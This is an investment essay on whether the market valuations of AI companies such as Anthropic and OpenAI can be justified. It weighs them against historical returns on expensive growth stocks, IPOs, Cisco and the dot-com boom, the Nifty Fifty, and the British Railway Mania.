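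The useful base rate is how often companies grow very fast for a short time and then fade. Moderna's revenue, for example, rose from under $1 billion in 2020 to more than $18 billion in 2021 because of its covid vaccine, then fell to about $3 billion by 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown fast for longer than Moderna did, by releasing a series of improved products.

For the next two or three years, the AI companies' own growth is probably a better guide than the record of earlier companies with similar revenue. The older record deserves more weight after that, because the AI companies would then need to keep growing fast from revenue of several hundred billion dollars, and even Amazon grew less than 20% a year from that size.

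### What the next few years could show

Next year's revenue matters a lot to buyers because every later year builds on it. In Cape Fear's calculation for Anthropic at $2 trillion, raising next year's revenue from $82 billion to $193 billion adds about nine percentage points a year to the buyer's return. The company is then 2.35 times as large in every later year, and a 2.35-fold gain spread over ten years is about 9% a year. Revenue of $143 billion in 2027 would put the return at roughly 8% to 11%, about what investors require from a risky stock.

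That calculation uses the same later growth in every case, but how quickly growth fades matters just as much. The next table shows three paths for Anthropic's revenue from its present $68 billion. In the second and third, revenue doubles in the first year. After that, each year's growth rate is either 70% or 50% of the previous year's, but never less than 4%, roughly the growth rate of the economy.

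| Third quarter times four | Steady 29% growth | Doubles, then slows gradually | Doubles, then slows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | $88 billion | $136 billion | $136 billion |
| 2028 | $113 billion | $231 billion | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $146 billion | $344 billion | $254 billion |
| 2031 | $244 billion | $572 billion | $304 billion |
| 2036 | $880 billion | $890 billion | $370 billion |

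The second and third paths have the same revenue in 2027, but by 2029 their revenues differ by $90 billion. One path justifies Anthropic's basic price, while the other reaches only about two-fifths of the required revenue. A quick slowdown is a realistic possibility. In You and Bye's description of how an AI company would normally mature, growth falls from 200% a year to 100%, then 50%, then 20% to 30%, which is close to halving each time.

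If Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion every quarter, its annual revenue would stay close to the gradual path until 2029, at $154 billion, $241 billion and $327 billion in successive years.

Anthropic's revenue could also grow much faster. In the spring, Tunguz sketched three scenarios for growing from about $30 billion to $200 billion, in three, four or seven years. The fastest had growth of 150% in the first year, to $75 billion, and Anthropic's run-rate passed $75 billion in about seven months. If revenue tripled over the next year and growth then halved each year, again with a minimum of 4%, revenue would reach about $1.07 trillion in 2036. That is more than the basic price requires, even with a quick slowdown.

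## What buyers of expensive growth stocks have earned

A company can grow quickly and still be a bad investment if its share price was based on even faster growth. To measure how often this happens, researchers have sorted companies by how expensive their shares were and followed every company in each group, including those that failed. Before 2007, expensive stocks usually returned less than cheap ones. Since then, expensive large companies have done much better.

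### Expensive and cheap stocks from 1968 to 1990

In the best-known comparison, *Contrarian Investment, Extrapolation, and Risk* (1994), Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny ranked companies on the New York and American stock exchanges by market capitalisation relative to book value for every April from 1968 to 1989. They then calculated what an investor would have earned over the next five years by putting equal amounts into each stock.

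The most expensive tenth of stocks, called glamour stocks, returned an average of 9.3% a year, while the cheapest tenth returned 19.8%. At those rates, $100 grows in five years to $156 in the first group and $247 in the second. Part of the gap arose because cheap companies tended to be small, and small companies did well in those years. Compared with companies of similar size, glamour stocks returned 4.3 percentage points a year less and cheap stocks returned 3.5 points more.

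Glamour stocks trailed similar-sized companies by 4.3 points a year for five years, so they would have matched them if their starting prices had been about 18% lower. Critics of AI prices usually allege a much larger error. In New Constructs' lowest scenario, for example, Anthropic was worth 93% less than its expected price.

Lakonishok and his co-authors thought investors had projected past growth too far into the future. In their 1993 draft, glamour stocks cost about three times as much per dollar of cash flow as the cheapest stocks. If a glamour company's cash flow grows 15% a year and a cheap company's grows 5%, the glamour company needs about 12 years to produce as much annual cash flow per dollar invested. The published paper found that the two groups' actual growth rates differed by much less than their prices relative to cash flow implied.

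A known flaw in the data made cheap stocks look better than they had been. In 1978 the company that supplied the accounts added thousands of businesses to its database, with up to five years of their past results, and many small companies were included because they had done well. Lakonishok and his co-authors reduced this bias by requiring five years of accounts before they counted any returns. They also found that the gap persisted among the largest fifth of companies, where the bias should be less serious.

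### Forecasts that were too high

Share prices show investors' expectations only indirectly. In *Expectations and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (1996), Rafael La Porta used a more direct measure, analysts' published forecasts of companies' earnings growth over the next three to five years. Between 1982 and 1991, the stocks with the lowest forecasts returned about 20 percentage points more in the following year than those with the highest.

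In *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2019), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, including La Porta, repeated the test with data from 1981 to the mid-2010s. Each December they sorted stocks into ten groups by forecast growth and held each group for a year. They reset the stocks to equal weights every month, according to CXO Advisory's summary of a later revision of the paper. The group with the lowest forecasts returned about 15% a year and the group with the highest about 3%. Analysts had expected earnings in the high-forecast group to grow by about 39% a year, but they grew by about 11%.

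The forecasts had some basis. Advisor Perspectives' *New Research on the Value Premium* (2020) explains that the top group contained more exceptional companies than the rest of the market, but there were too few to justify its prices. Bordalo and colleagues write that fast earnings growth predicts "future Googles but not as many as analysts believe".

Investors can be right that fast-growing companies are more likely to become giants and still pay too much for their shares. Suppose that 1 in 100 ordinary companies becomes a giant, compared with 5 in 100 companies whose profits have recently grown fast. Investors notice the difference but exaggerate it, pricing the fast growers as if 15 in 100 will become giants. If a share in a future giant is worth $1,000 today and a share in any other company is worth $20, investors will pay $167 for a share in a fast grower. On average, that share is worth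 only $69, less than half what they paid.

Robert Arnott, Feifei Li and Katrina Sherrerd reached a similar estimate by a different method. They took share prices from the end of 1956 and calculated what each stock would have been worth to a buyer who knew its results through 2007. According to CXO Advisory, expensive companies did grow faster than cheap ones, but investors had paid about twice the fair premium for that growth. For example, an expensive company that deserved a multiple 50% higher than a cheap one's traded at a multiple about 100% higher.

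### Whether cheap stocks are riskier

Eugene Fama and Kenneth French offered a different explanation in 1992. Cheap companies are often in trouble. If they are likely to fail in a recession, when people most need their savings, investors will hold them only for a higher return. Expensive companies would then return less because they are safer, not because investors made a mistake. Chan and Lakonishok, in *Value and Growth Investing*, report that researchers generally agreed that cheap stocks had earned more on average, but not on why.

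Lakonishok and colleagues tested this by checking whether cheap stocks did worse than glamour stocks in recessions and sharp market falls. Cheap stocks did not do worse, and over longer periods they beat glamour stocks quite consistently. But the United States had only four recessions between 1968 and 1990, and later evidence is less clear. In the first three months of 2020, when the pandemic began, the Russell 1000 Value, an index of cheap large American companies, lost 27%, while its growth counterpart lost 14%.

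Stocks with the highest growth forecasts usually swing more than the market, so it is unlikely that investors accepted their low returns in exchange for safety. AI companies' shares are similarly volatile, as Anthropic's first two weeks of trading showed.

The two explanations differ more about whether past prices were fair than about what buyers should expect. Whichever is right, people who bought the most expensive stocks between 1968 and 1990 earned less than people who bought cheap ones.

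### Growth stocks since 2007

After 2007 the pattern reversed. In the ten years to the end of 2024, the Russell 1000 Growth index returned about 16.8% a year, enough to turn $100 into $472, while the Russell 1000 Value index returned about 8.5% a year, enough to turn it into $226. Unlike the older studies, these indexes give large companies more weight, so the success of a few giants such as Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia has more effect on their returns.

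Robert Arnott, Campbell Harvey and two co-authors examined the first part of this period in *Reports of Value's Death May Be Greatly Exaggerated* (2021). Cheap stocks lost 55% relative to expensive ones between 2007 and mid-2020, by Fama and French's standard measure. Much of that loss occurred because the gap between the two groups' multiples widened to almost the largest on record. Buyers of growth stocks therefore gained partly because later buyers paid even higher multiples. This can continue for many years, as Tesla's shareholders have seen, but each further gain of this kind requires the gap to widen again.

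The other part of their explanation is that companies usually treat research spending as a cost rather than an investment, so it doesn't appear in book value. A software company with valuable technology can therefore look expensive relative to its book value when it is not. After adjusting for this, Arnott and his co-authors found that cheap stocks did better. The problem is probably severe for Anthropic, whose most valuable assets are its models and what its staff know.

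The older results may also have weakened because investors learned about them. Some will avoid glamour stocks once they know the returns tend to be poor, and prices should fall until the expected return is closer to normal. This effect is hard to distinguish in the data from a long run of good luck for large technology companies.

### Returns after a company lists

Anthropic and SpaceX only began public trading in 2026, so the record of newly listed companies is especially relevant to them. Jay Ritter, an emeritus professor at the University of Florida, maintains the standard American data. His *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) covers 9,253 companies that listed between 1980 and 2024. Investors who bought at the first day's closing price earned 19.1% on average over the next three years, 20.5 percentage points less than the market. An earlier edition (Ritter, 2025) reports an almost identical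 gap, equivalent to 5.4% a year.

Technology companies did better, particularly those with substantial sales. The table measures returns from the first closing price and leaves out companies that listed in 1999 or 2000. Sales are in 2024 dollars.

| Technology companies listed 1980 to 2023 | Number | Return over three years | Compared with the market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 2,689 | 42.3% | 5.1 points behind |
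| Sales under $100 million | 1,726 | 36.4% | 15.6 points behind |
| Sales over $100 million | 963 | 53.1% | 13.7 points ahead |
| Sales over $100 million, making a loss | 417 | 41.2% | 11.1 points ahead |

Anthropic belongs in the last row, which is one of the better results in the data for buyers of expensive growth companies. But the table leaves out the two years when investors were most enthusiastic about technology, which account for nearly a fifth of all technology listings since 1980. Venture-backed technology companies that listed between 1999 and 2024, including the dot-com years, lost an average of 13% over three years and trailed the market by 19.6 percentage points.

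Price also matters. The median technology company that listed in 2025 had an offer price of 11.8 times sales, compared with 26.5 in 1999 and 31.7 in 2000. Ritter divides basic market capitalisation by trailing revenue. By that measure, Anthropic was valued at about 32 times sales at its offer price of $83, close to the 2000 median, and 37 times at the first close. But the technology companies that listed in 2000 had median sales of $12 million, while Anthropic had $35 billion.

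Currency's *Mind the expectation gap* (2026) reports that only 14 of 4,110 companies with more than $100 million of sales listed at a price above 40 times sales. Twelve of the 14 did worse than the market over three years, and the average shortfall was 15.4 points. Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs*, which also uses Ritter's data, reports a loss of 44.8% and a much larger shortfall of 58.5 points for the same price range.

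The two figures probably describe different buyers. Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026) repeats the 15.4-point figure and says it measures returns from the first close. It also shows every cheaper group beating the market, while large companies as a whole trailed it by 3.2 points. The most expensive group has only fourteen of the 4,110 companies, far too few to pull the average down that much. The group figures would fit better as returns from the offer price, because large companies outside the dot-com years beat the market by about 13 points on that basis. If so, even investors who got shares in the most expensive group at the offer price trailed the market, and those who bought after the first-day jump did much worse.

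Carson Group's companies also jumped 93.6% on their first day, compared with 35.4% for Currency's 14 companies. Carson Group may have sorted companies by their first closing price, which would put some in the top group just because they had jumped. The market returned only about 14% over the three years after these listings, compared with about 40% after an average listing. Many of the companies probably listed shortly before a general fall in share prices, so their multiples may not be the only cause of the bad result.

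Anthropic was valued at just below 40 times sales by Ritter's method and about 50 times on a fully diluted share count. SpaceX was far above 40 times sales however its shares were counted. Carson Group puts it at roughly 91 times and Currency at 96.

Recent large listings have also trailed the market on average. Reuters' *SpaceX debut draws a crowd* (2026) examined the 50 companies with the highest valuations at listing in the previous five years. Shares bought at the offer price had gained 27% on average by May 2026, while the same money in the S&P 500 had gained 53%. About three-quarters of the companies did worse than the index.

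Most of the 27% average gain came from two chip designers, Astera Labs, which had risen over 700%, and Arm, which had risen about 400%. The other 48 companies had gained only about 5% on average.

The evidence on the largest listings is less discouraging. Wealth Professional's *IPOs* found no clear underperformance among the ten largest ever, but ten companies are too few to show much. Three years is also a short time to judge a price that depends on revenue ten years away. Ritter told Schwab that Apple's stock did worse than the market for its first 22 years of trading.

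### The Nifty Fifty

The longest test of high prices is the Nifty Fifty, a group of admired American growth companies whose shares many investors in the early 1970s thought they could buy and never sell. In December 1972 the shares traded at an average of 41.9 times earnings, compared with 18.9 for the S&P 500, according to figures from the finance professor Jeremy Siegel in The Investments Blog's *Nifty Fifty* (2012). Hirschey's *Cisco and the Kids (corrected)* (2001) gives 37.3 and 18.2. By either count, the group cost about twice as much as the market relative to earnings.

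The Nifty Fifty then fell more than 40% by late 1974, according to Real Investment Advice's *Are the Magnificent Seven in a Bubble?*, and became a standard example of investors' folly. But the whole market fell by nearly half in the same period. Siegel followed the group until August 1998 and found that someone who bought all fifty stocks at the 1972 peak would have nearly matched the S&P 500, which returned 12.7% a year.

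An earnings multiple about twice the market's was therefore close to fair over 26 years. Ignoring dividends, a company that starts at 2.2 times the market's multiple and ends at the market's multiple needs its earnings to grow only about 3 percentage points a year faster than other companies' over that period to match the market's return.

Results varied widely by company. Siegel found that the cigarette maker Philip Morris returned nearly 19% a year. Its buyers could have paid almost four times the 1972 price and still matched the index. Technology companies did poorly, according to mariascap (2019), an investment blog that summarises Siegel's article. Texas Instruments, the best of a group that also included IBM, Xerox and Digital Equipment, returned only 9.1% a year. Its buyers could have paid no more than about 43% of the 1972 price to match the index.

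The investor Howard Marks, quoted by eInvesting for Beginners, says that about half of the Nifty Fifty were durable growth companies that returned a respectable amount over 25 years, even from their highest prices. Consumer brands and drug companies were prominent among the winners. In 1972 many people would probably have expected computers and photocopiers to grow faster than cigarettes. Computers did, but the companies that led the computer industry in 1972 did not keep most of the gains.

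Siegel later found the same problem over a longer period in *The Future for Investors* (2005), which compared IBM with Standard Oil of New Jersey, now part of ExxonMobil, from 1950 to 2003. IBM's revenue and profits grew faster, but Standard Oil's shareholders earned slightly more, 14.4% a year against 13.8%, because they had paid less for their shares and could reinvest larger dividends at low prices. Siegel concluded that investors should often avoid the fastest-growing stocks, according to Crossing Wall Street's *The Future for Investors Is Bright*.

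The Nifty Fifty are at best a partial precedent for AI. They traded at 42 times *profit*, whereas Anthropic now trades at 42 times trailing *revenue*. Most of the fifty had also been profitable for many years, so investors had to judge how long the companies' success would last rather than whether they would ever earn a normal margin.

### A few companies produce most of the gains

In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder calculated that shareholders in about 25,300 American companies gained almost $35 trillion more between 1926 and 2016 than they would have by holding short-term government debt. Ninety companies accounted for half of that extra gain, and the best-performing 4% accounted for all of it.

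As a group, the other 96% of stocks matched the return on government debt, because the gains of some offset the losses of others. But more than half of all stocks did worse than government debt over their whole time on the market.

Results become this uneven even when every price is fair, because a stock can lose no more than 100% but its gains can compound without limit. Suppose each stock rises 60% or falls 40% each year with equal probability, for an average gain of 10% a year. After ten years, a $100 investment is worth $259 on average. But it is worth only $82 if the stock has five good years and five bad ones. About 62% of stocks end at or below that level, and only 17% beat the average.

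Returns on new listings show a similar spread. Novel Investor's *The Hype and Hot Air Around IPOs* reports, using Ritter's data, that investors who bought at the first closing price had lost money on 60% of companies after three years and on the same proportion after five.

A simplified example shows how most expensive stocks can lose money even though their average price was right. Ten companies have shares at $100 each, and each has a 10% chance of becoming dominant. In ten years, shares in a dominant company will be worth $1,980, and shares in any other company $20. The average is $216, so buyers at $100 can expect 8% a year, the same as the market return in this example. The table shows the result of buying one share of each for $1,000 in total.

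| Outcome | Value after ten years | Return per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company becomes dominant | $2,160 | 8.0% |
| Two become dominant | $4,120 | 15.2% |
| None becomes dominant | $200 | −14.9% |
| One succeeds, but its shares reach only $1,000 | $1,180 | 1.7% |

In the first row, nine of the ten stocks lose 80% of their value. Viewed individually, those nine look like bad purchases and the tenth looks brilliant, although all ten were fairly priced.

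The results of ten companies are weak evidence of whether prices are too high, even if the companies were chosen in advance and none was left out. Suppose each company's chance of success were really 5%, so that a fair price would be $55 instead of $100. If the companies' results are independent, the probability that exactly one of the ten succeeds is 32%, compared with 39% if $100 were fair. Nine failures and one success would therefore be almost no evidence either way. Averages over thousands of companies, such as Ritter's, are much more informative.

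### One company or a basket

Someone who buys a single expensive stock will most likely earn less than the market, even if the price is fair. That is true of most stocks, but especially those whose value depends on a small chance of enormous success. People who buy a large group of expensive stocks have done less badly. The average shortfall was a few percentage points a year in the older studies, and large growth companies have been well ahead since 2007.

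However, a basket of AI companies may protect investors less than a basket of fifty companies in many industries. In the ten-stock example, each company succeeds or fails independently, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would probably all suffer if AI spending fell. A basket may also miss the winner. Google had a market capitalisation of $28 billion after its first day of trading in August 2004 and is now worth trillions, but its shares were not yet listed during the dot-com boom.

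Size is another difference. In the example, one stock has to rise almost twentyfold to make up for the others. Anthropic's valuation has risen 24-fold since March 2025, and another twentyfold rise would make the company worth about $29 trillion, more than a third of today's American stock market.

If such a rise is not possible, a small chance of success does not justify the price. Suppose that in ten years Anthropic's shares will be worth either five times their present price or one-fifth of it, and that buyers want only the market's return of 8% a year. At the present number of shares, a fivefold rise would take Anthropic's market capitalisation to about $7.4 trillion, about 50% more than Nvidia's at its 2025 peak. The present price is then fair only if the chance of a fivefold rise is about 41%, compared with a 10% chance of success for each company in the example.

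## What earlier technology booms delivered

Investors have paid very high prices for shares in new technologies before, and several of those technologies succeeded. The internet changed how people shop and communicate, and British railways eventually earned more than even the optimists of the 1840s had expected. But many people who bought near the top of those booms lost money, because the revenue came decades late or went to other companies.

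### Cisco after March 2000

Cisco makes routers and switches that direct internet traffic. On 27 March 2000 its shares closed at $80.06, and it passed Microsoft to become the world's most valuable company. The Los Angeles Times article *Cisco Edges Microsoft in Market Valuation* (2000) put Cisco's market capitalisation at $555.4 billion, on sales of $15 billion and profit of $2.6 billion over the previous twelve months. That was 37 times sales and 214 times profit.

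Cisco (2000) reported sales of $4.92 billion for the quarter that ended in April, 55% more than a year earlier. At its March share price, the company was valued at 28 times annualized sales (that quarter's sales times four), or 30 times on a fully diluted share count. The same multiples for Anthropic in December 2026 are 22 and 29.

Cisco's growth was still speeding up when its shares began to fall. In August 2000, CNN Money's *Cisco beats Street* (2000) reported that quarterly revenue had risen 61%, but the share price was already 18% below its March peak. Many of Cisco's customers were young internet and telephone companies spending investors' money, and they cut their orders when that money ran out. Cisco's revenue fell 15% in fiscal 2002. By October 2002 its market capitalisation was around $60 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

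Under Damodaran's August 2026 assumptions for Anthropic, a 10% discount rate and a 30% margin after tax, Cisco needed about $333 billion in annual revenue by 2010 to justify its peak share price. Reaching that would have taken growth of 33% a year. Cisco's revenue in fiscal 2010 was $40 billion, about an eighth of the required amount. Two decades after the peak, it was still only roughly $50 billion a year, according to Wccftech's *24 Years Ago Cisco Beat Microsoft & Became World’s Most Valuable Company*.

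Cisco's share price passed its 2000 record on 10 December 2025, closing at $80.25. Yearly profit had nearly quadrupled since 2000, to about $10 billion, but the price-to-earnings multiple had fallen from 214 to about 31. With the same number of shares, those two changes would have left the price 43% below its peak. Buybacks made up the difference by cutting the number of shares from 6.9 billion to about 4 billion. Tesla's share count rose instead, so its market capitalisation was a third higher when its share price returned to its 2021 peak.

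Consumer prices nearly doubled during those 25 years, so $80 bought only a little more than half as much as it had at the start. Cisco began paying dividends in 2011, but even with those, people who bought at the peak earned far less than they would have from the S&P 500, which returned about seven times the original investment. *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years* (Vlastelica and Reinicke, 2025) attributes the new record largely to spending on AI.

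### Sun, Amazon and Webvan

Sun Microsystems made powerful computers that ran many early websites. Its shares reached $64 in 2000, valuing the company at about ten times its revenue. According to Computerwoche's *Sun shines on silver anniversary*, the stock then lost 80% in a year, and quarterly revenue fell 43%.

Scott McNealy, Sun's chief executive, explained in a 2002 interview with BusinessWeek why the company's earlier share price of ten times revenue had made no sense to him. To repay a buyer in ten years, Sun would have had to pay out all its revenue as dividends and spend nothing on parts, taxes, research or its 39,000 employees, while still keeping its sales steady. Sun Microsystems' *Form 10-K* (2002) gives revenue of $12.5 billion that year and about 39,400 employees.

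McNealy's arithmetic leaves out growth, which was why investors had paid so much. By his method, Anthropic's basic market capitalisation equals 22 years of revenue at the present rate, but only five years of revenue if quarterly revenue keeps rising by $5.4 billion a quarter. With that growth and a 30% margin, it would equal almost ten years of profit, not counting the return shareholders want while they wait.

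Under Damodaran's assumptions, a company valued at ten times sales needs revenue to grow about 20% a year for ten years to justify its price. Sun had been growing faster than that before the crash. Dataquest's *Sun A CEO's Last Stand* reports that its sales later fell 48% and its share price dropped to about $4. Oracle bought the company in 2010 for the equivalent of less than $2.40 per original share.

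Amazon's shares fell further than Sun's did in the first year, from $107 in December 1999 to about $6 in September 2001, and did not recover until October 2009. Adjusted for a later split, the 1999 peak was $5.33, and the shares ended 2025 at about $231. People who bought at the peak and held until then had 43 times their money, compared with almost eight times for the S&P 500.

At its peak Amazon was worth about $37 billion, or 22 times its 1999 sales. To justify that value at a 30% profit margin, it needed about $22 billion of revenue by 2009. It took in $24.5 billion that year but kept less than 4% of it as profit. At 5%, a more realistic margin for a retailer, it needed about $130 billion of revenue, which it reached in 2016. By then much of its profit came from renting out computing power, a business that did not exist in 1999.

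Amazon also had to survive until then, and it might have run out of cash if it had not sold almost $700 million of convertible bonds a few weeks before the Nasdaq peaked.

*Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) names the online grocer Webvan among the companies that became a punchline. Webvan was worth about $8 billion after its first day of trading in November 1999 and went bankrupt in July 2001. Many people now order groceries online, but from other companies.

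An investor who put equal amounts into Amazon at its peak and each of four companies that went to zero would have slightly beaten the index by the end of 2025, but would have trailed it with five failures. Almost nobody in 1999 could have known which five or six companies to choose.

### British railways in the 1840s

The dot-com boom was small next to the British Railway Mania. In 1847, the peak year for construction, investors spent about £44 million on railways, nearly as much as the national government's budget. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, Odlyzko (2010) estimates that the equivalent in the American economy when he was writing would be more than $1 trillion in a single year.

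British railways took in £6 million in 1845. Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies technology booms, calculates that investors' plans implied revenue of about £60 million a year by 1850 to 1852. That would have been more than a tenth of national output and as much as the country paid in taxes. Revenue in 1852 was actually £15 million. It had grown about 14% a year, which is fast for such a large industry, but the plans required at least 39%.

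Railway promoters forecast demand by hiring "traffic takers", who counted the people and goods already moving along nearby roads and canals and estimated a new line's revenue from the count. The method was remarkably accurate in the 1830s, when there were few railways, but it failed badly in the 1840s. One reason was probably that a count for one line made little allowance for rival lines planned for the same travellers. Each forecast could look reasonable even when the forecasts could not all come true. Cornell and Damodaran describe the same problem in big new markets.

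Railway revenue kept growing while shareholders' income fell sharply. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) reports that revenue at the ten largest railways rose 44% between 1847 and 1850. But the length of line they operated rose 110%, so each mile earned nearly a third less. Dividends at established railways fell from 7.3% of the shares' face value in July 1847 to 2.9% at the end of 1850.

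People who bought established railway shares at the August 1845 peak had lost 44% by the end of 1850, including dividends. From January 1843 to the end of 1850, railway shareholders gained about 7% in total, while shareholders in large non-railway companies gained 57%. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in a railway that had risen from £50 to £120 each and then dropped to £20.

Shares in new railways were riskier still, because investors paid for them in instalments. Someone might put down £5 on a £50 share and owe the other £45 as construction went on. If a fully paid share rose to £60, the £5 stake was worth £15. If it fell to £40, the holder still owed £45 for a share worth £40.

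By 1905 British and Irish railways took in £109.4 million a year, well above the £60 million implied in the 1840s. Britain eventually built a network about as large as the optimists had imagined, but roughly half a century later than they expected.

### Whether railway investors were irrational

Odlyzko considers the railway mania convincing proof that markets can be badly wrong. He argues that anyone could have compared the planned revenue with the size of the economy, and newspapers repeatedly warned investors. Almost no one made the comparison, because people focused on whether companies could finish the lines rather than on who would use them.

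Campbell thinks investors were short-sighted but otherwise rational. For each of 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, he compared railways' dividend yields (a year's dividends divided by the share price) with those of 22 large companies in other industries. A low yield means an expensive share. After allowing for size and risk, railways looked significantly overpriced in 80 of the weeks. When he also allowed for how much each company's dividends actually grew over the next two years, there were no such weeks. When he allowed for six years of growth instead, there were 41.

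So investors seem to have forecast dividends well for the next two years but badly after that. Campbell argues that the later fall was hard to foresee because it followed a potato blight, a poor harvest and the financial crisis of 1847.

This defence works better for the harvest than for the new lines, because investors could see the competition coming. Parliament authorised 2,700 miles of railway in 1845 and another 4,538 in 1846, compared with a whole network of about 2,000 miles in 1843. A share can also be mispriced even if investors forecast two years of its dividends correctly. Campbell's test had only about 40 companies to compare each week, so it could easily miss moderate overpricing.

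Inexperienced investors don't explain the mistakes of the British Railway Mania. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner (2012) examined official lists of people who had promised money to new railways. Women and clergymen, stereotypically naive investors, supplied 1.2% of the capital, while merchants supplied 31%. Railway insiders' investments did no better than those of other experienced people. The large number of professional investors in AI companies is therefore little reassurance that the shares are priced correctly.

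In an earlier paper, *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, Campbell and Turner (2010) also tested whether railway shares fell because the technology's adoption made its risks harder to spread, as Pástor and Veronesi's model of technological revolutions would suggest. They found little evidence for this explanation.

*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes a railway boom in the 1830s, about half as large as the one in the 1840s, that was profitable for investors who held on through the crash. That success helped cause the disaster of the 1840s, because people remembered that the sceptics had been wrong the last time.

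### What happened to industries that doubled in price

Famous booms are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that ended in a crash. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) examines all 40 cases between 1928 and 2012 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. The title refers to Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance.

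In 21 of the 40 cases, the industry's shares then crashed, which the study defines as a fall of at least 40% from some point within the next two years. The usual chance of such a crash was 14%. Crashes were more common after larger rises. Of the 15 industries that had risen by at least 150% on both measures, 12 crashed.

Across all 40 cases, shareholders gained an average of 7% over the next year and nothing over two years, about the same as the market. The industries that crashed lost 42% on average over two years, while the others gained 46%. Selling at the first sign of a boom was often too early, because even in the cases that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average before they peaked. Computer hardware shares qualified as a boom in March 1999, doubled again over the next year, and a year later were 32% below their March 1999 level.

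Several signs separated the two groups:

| At the time the industry qualified | Later crashed | Did not crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies that had issued many new shares in the past year | 34% | 22% |
| Gain in the second year of the rise | 123 points | 91 points |
| Change in volatility rank among all shares | Up 9 points | Down 3 points |
| Market's price relative to ten years of average profit | 25 | 19 |
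| Sales growth | 29% | 23% |

Crashes were also more common when shares in an industry's younger companies had risen faster than shares in its older ones. Heavy trading did not distinguish the groups, and the difference in sales growth (last row) is too small to be reliable.

The 40 cases also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the 21 crashes come from only about eight periods, and five of the crashes began in 1999 or 2000. Greenwood and colleagues repeated the test on 107 cases in other countries and found a similar crash rate, 53 out of 107, though many of those came from the same worldwide booms.

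This test is hard to apply to AI companies. Nvidia's market capitalisation rose only about 16% between July 2024 and late 2026, far too little to qualify. Anthropic and SpaceX have been public for less than six months, and OpenAI isn't public. Anthropic's valuation has risen by much more than the test requires, but such rises are more common for single companies than for whole industries.

Some of the warning signs of a crash are present. Anthropic and SpaceX sold record amounts of new shares in 2026, and the youngest AI companies have gained the most. In late 2025, the American stock market was priced at about 40 times its average annual profit over the previous ten years, well above the average for the industries that crashed. Fast-growing revenue is the best evidence that AI prices are fair, but it would not have helped investors distinguish the industries that crashed from those that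 did not.

### AI beside the earlier booms

In late 2024 Deutsche Bank compared AI companies' price-to-sales multiples with those of the dot-com boom. The Decoder's *AI valuations soar past dotcom-era highs* reports multiples of nearly 40 for OpenAI, at a valuation of $157 billion, and 50 for Anthropic, which was then seeking a valuation of up to $40 billion. Microsoft and Oracle had peaked at around 30. The comparison favored the AI companies because it used their expected revenue and the older companies' past revenue.

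The warning has been wrong so far. OpenAI's target valuation is now eight times as high as in 2024, and Anthropic's market capitalisation is about 37 times the valuation it was seeking then. But their valuations have fallen as multiples of revenue, to 31 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic, based on third-quarter revenue times four.

The next table uses full-year revenue. Nvidia's figures are for its financial year to January 2026, and OpenAI's revenue is the estimate for 2026.

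| | Market capitalisation | Price-to-sales multiple | Price-to-earnings multiple | Latest yearly growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco, March 2000 | $555 billion | 37 | 214 | 55% |
| Microsoft, March 2000 | $542 billion | 25 | 62 | 16% |
| Nvidia, late 2026 | $3.6 trillion | 17 | 30 | 65% |
| Anthropic, December 2026 | $1.47 trillion | 42 | None | 12-fold |
| OpenAI, at its target | $1.25 trillion | 36 | None | 2.7-fold |

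Anthropic and OpenAI are valued at multiples of revenue like Cisco's in 2000. They are growing much faster than Cisco was, but they make losses, while Cisco made a profit. Nvidia is far cheaper relative to profit than Cisco was, which is the clearest difference from 2000, but that depends on Nvidia's profit lasting. Nvidia sells to AI companies and their cloud providers, much as Cisco sold to internet companies, and Cisco made a loss the year after its peak. If Nvidia's revenue fell 30% and its net margin dropped from 56% to 40%, its price-to-earnings ratio would double to 60 at the same share price.

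Demand for AI is also easier to check than demand for data networks was in the 1990s. Telecom executives claimed at the time that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year, when it was only roughly doubling each year. Companies built long-distance fibre networks for traffic that did not come in time. Anthropic's twelvefold growth is in money that customers have paid, though some of them may yet decide that what they bought was not worth the price.

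Damodaran's $5 trillion of required AI revenue is about 4% of present world output, while railway investors were counting on revenue of more than 10% of Britain's output. The required growth rates are closer, at 35% a year for ten years for AI and at least 39% a year for up to seven years for the railways.

Cisco's April 2000 accounts show about $15 billion of cash and investments and no long-term borrowing, so debt did not cause the loss of about 90% in its share price. Borrowing has more effect on whether a company survives and how far the damage spreads. William Quinn, a historian of bubbles whom Harford interviewed, observes that a crash does limited harm when banks have stayed out of the boom.

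Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, which is 13 times its current annual revenue. Like the instalments on railway shares, those payments fall due whether or not customers arrive.

### Why shareholders can lose when a technology succeeds

The simplest reason is delay. At a discount rate of 10%, a buyer who correctly forecast the size of the business but expected it ten years too early would have paid more than two and a half times the fair price.

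The money may also go to companies that investors can't yet buy. Someone who owned every internet stock in March 2000 had no stake in Google, which was still private, or in Facebook, which did not exist.

Competition passes much of the rest to customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovating companies in the United States kept 3.7% of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001, as Harford reports. Damodaran's $5 trillion of AI revenue would produce $1 trillion of yearly profit at a 20% margin. If AI companies kept 3.7% of the benefits of AI, earning that much would require benefits of $27 trillion a year, more than a fifth of present world output. The $27 trillion is an overestimate, because Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on investment, while the $1 trillion includes that return.

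## How much of the revenue reaches shareholders

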